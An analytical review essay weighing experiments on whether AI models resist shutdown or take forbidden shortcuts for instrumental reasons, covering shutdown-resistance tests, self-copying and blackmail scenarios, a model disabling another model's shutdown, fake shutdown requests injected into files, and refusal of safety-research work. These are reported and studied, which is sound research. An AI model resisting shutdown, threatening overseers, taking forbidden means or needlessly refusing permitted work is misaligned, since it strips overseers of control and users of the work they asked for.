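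Because the two copies differ only in their beliefs, the difference in their behaviour is good evidence about what drives it. In the 87% condition, though, the same action serves both the task and the reward, and the model sacrifices its promise, so this isn't the evidence TurnTrout asked for, of a system choosing reward over its task. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other aim. The promise test gave the models no chance to seize the grader or avoid shutdown, so it doesn't show whether they would guard their reward as Ring and Orseau's theory predicts.

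### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In the best-known test of shutdown avoidance, the non-profit Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the user told it to rank shutdown above everything else.

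A team at Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which reports a similar test run 1,000 times in each of several versions. The team applied a stricter standard than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately. Trying to save its work first counted as a failure.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
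|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until it was imminent | 7% |
| In advance, that a shutdown might come and it must allow it | 84% |
| In advance, that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down, but only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions were a simpler explanation than a survival drive, but allowed that the models might have a mild preference for survival that this test was too noisy to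 detect.

Palisade's researchers had not claimed that the models had a general drive to survive, and they too think the models resisted shutdown mainly to finish the task. The remaining dispute is whether this is evidence for instrumental convergence. In the comments on the reply, one Palisade researcher distinguishes a "narrow" form, where a model sees that being shut down would stop its current task, from a "general" form, where training has made it preserve itself whatever its instructions. He finds the narrow form much less worrying because a sentence in the prompt can override it. A critic answers that instrumental convergence was never supposed to involve a separate general drive, since an AI could receive a new goal in every session and work out each time that it should stay on.

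The critic seems right about what the thesis says. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged only because it would play less chess. An agent that has finished its task has no such reason, so the thesis predicts the last row of the table. But a model that just wants to do as it is told would behave the same way. It would resist when it thought the user wanted the answers more than the shutdown, and comply when the user said otherwise. The experiment therefore shows that the models pursued a useful means, and makes a drive to survive for its own sake less likely. It doesn't show whether they resisted out of devotion to the task or because they misread the instruction. The difference matters in practice because clearer wording fixes only the misreading.

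Thorstad adds that Palisade studied only one task, in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), tried to remove both the artificial setting and the doubt about who was asking. They inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work, some from standard benchmarks and some from real developers' sessions. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature that would prove the request genuine. They ran 63,000 such tests on seven models.

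Non-compliance was rare, averaging 0.8% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. On the same benchmark, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol failed to comply 0.3% of the time.

Without the signature check, the Terminal-Bench rates rose to 47.5% for Qwen and 23% for Fable 5. Some of this may be sensible caution. A model that obeys every shutdown request it reads is easy to shut down, but anyone who can add text to its input can do it. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none.

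The signature check doesn't explain all of the non-compliance, however. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid. In one benchmark test, Kimi K3 verified a request and then asked to postpone because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted", which is a clear example of instrumental reasoning on a very small scale. When a separate model classified the stated reasons, 22% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, or about 0.8% of all responses there, gave priority to the task as the reason.

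If models resist being stopped because they want to finish the task, they should stop resisting when someone cancels it. Requests that announced a cancellation did produce the lowest non-compliance in all three settings. In the developers' sessions, non-compliance was 0.3% for these requests and 2.7% for a plain order to stop. But it was also only 0.4% for an emergency halt in the name of a human overseer, which didn't cancel the task, so the wording may matter more than whether the task is cancelled.

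In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models 2,800 system administration tasks. In half of the tasks, the instructions said that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. A judge model flagged power-seeking in 2% of tasks without this threat and 1% with it. When the instructions announced a review for shortcuts, the rate was 2.1% with or without the threat. After correction against human judgements, the models' average rates ranged from 0% to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, which Azarm and colleagues suspect is partly due to hallucination.

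This is evidence against a strong survival drive, but it is a weak test of instrumental convergence because the easiest way to avoid termination was to do the work well. At 69%, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the threshold as its reason for going back to repair tasks it had failed, which an owner would probably have wanted it to do.

### Making a shortcut useful or useless

The clearest evidence that usefulness itself affects behaviour comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven office-like tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's computing budget or disabling the controls that would end a training run. The researchers then changed one feature of the situation at a time and ran each version 210 times.

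| Situation | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful, with the official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with success described as critical | 1.9% |
| The same again, with existential stakes added | 1.4% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Forbidden but useful, with the official route blocked | 17.6% |

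Necessity had a large effect, while dramatic language had no visible effect. Imitation of stories about rebellious machines is a poor fit for this result, since existential stakes should bring such stories to mind. The comparison between the two permitted shortcuts is especially helpful because their usefulness differs while permission stays the same. In most cases the models tried the official route first and took the shortcut when that failed.

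Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which a model took a shortcut, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took one. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked, but in only four of 18 when they had an approved way to report the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they caution that the behaviour does not by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. They varied how useful a means was for a given task, whereas the thesis is about what happens across many different final goals.

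Results like these may also become outdated quickly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when four frontier models worked as coding assistants on safety research, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused the work. In September 2026, UK AISI, the same British government institute, reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks show that a model will use forbidden means, but a higher rate alone doesn't show whether the cause is the model's goal, its training data or how it interpreted the instructions.

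### Stories, prompts and imitation

Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* makes the sceptical case. It discusses a story the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told in a lecture about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being shut down. The essay cites transcripts from Apollo Research, in which the experimenters told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost". They also supplied an email explaining that the company was about to replace the model because the company no longer shared this goal, and describing how the model could copy itself.

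Hinton replied with essentially Omohundro's argument, that an agent must survive to achieve the goals people give it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagreed, saying that someone who goes to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources to make sure of getting it.

The prompt is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot had a survival instinct. It is a weaker reason to doubt instrumental convergence, because the experimenters told the model to care about renewable energy and not about itself, so copying itself was still a means. The email is a stronger reason, because the model may just have been playing along with such an obvious hint. Like Gallow's point about becoming a billionaire, Mitchell's coffee example suggests that a useful means may not be worth pursuing. But Quanta Magazine goes too far in concluding that today's systems show no evidence of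 having developed goals of their own, because training led the late version of o3 to put the grader ahead of its developers, though nobody told it to.

Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, in which 16 models worked for fictional companies. In one scenario, Claude learned from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. In another, according to LawAI, every model leaked confidential documents at least sometimes when its goal conflicted with its user's, with rates from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99% or 100% for several others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, objects that harmful action was the only way to preserve the model's goal, and that some models cited the company's interests rather than their own. It concludes that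 the evidence cannot yet distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns triggered by the scenario.

Some behaviour fits imitation better than instrumental reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of *another* model with which its past interactions had been good. The prompts did not stress finishing any task, and it is not obvious how protecting the other model would have helped with one. A second Fortune article (2026) mentions that models may have learned from human writing to protect others.

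There is direct evidence that text about AI can shape a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about aligned and misaligned AI. More documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while more about aligned AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Imitation is therefore a plausible explanation, though it doesn't fit every result. A model copying stories about machines that fight to survive should resist most when it is told that it will be wiped and replaced, but Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 such runs.

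### Varying the goal

A decisive experiment would change the form of the goal while holding capability and instructions fixed. The closest existing studies have not done this. The MONA experiments varied the time horizon of the training objective, but measured cheating on tests instead of resistance to shutdown. Cullen and colleagues trained models to lack preferences between shorter and longer lives, which tests a remedy for instrumental convergence rather than the thesis itself.

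Experimenters could train several copies of one model further, each toward a different goal, and then give them all the same tools, the same neutral instructions and the same easy opportunity to block a shutdown. A commenter on the reply to Palisade suggests a similar experiment, in which shutdown conflicts with a drive that comes from fine-tuning rather than from the prompt.

| Goal that training gives the copy | What it should do if resistance comes from the goal |
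|---|---|
| As many translated pages as possible, with no end date | Block the shutdown |
| Ten translated pages, already finished and checked | Accept the shutdown |
| Never translate a page without permission | Accept the shutdown |
| As little electricity use on this machine as possible | Accept the shutdown, or bring it about |

If the models were imitating stories about AI or misreading instructions, the four copies should resist about equally often, because they would have read the same stories and received the same instructions. If the goal causes the resistance, it should be common only in the first row. The experimenters would need to test many goals of each form, about code, gardens or chess as well as translation. They could also vary the deadline in the first row from an hour to a year, and cap the number of pages that count.

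The main difficulty is knowing whether training has produced the intended goal. A copy trained to translate as many pages as possible might instead have learned to please its grader, or to translate whatever is in front of it. Before mentioning shutdown, the experimenters would have to test each copy in unfamiliar situations where these goals lead to different choices. They would also have to hide the purpose of the experiment, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently. Partly for this reason, Højmark and colleagues used training documents to give their models false beliefs, and the experimenters could use the same technique to tell the copies about the shutdown.
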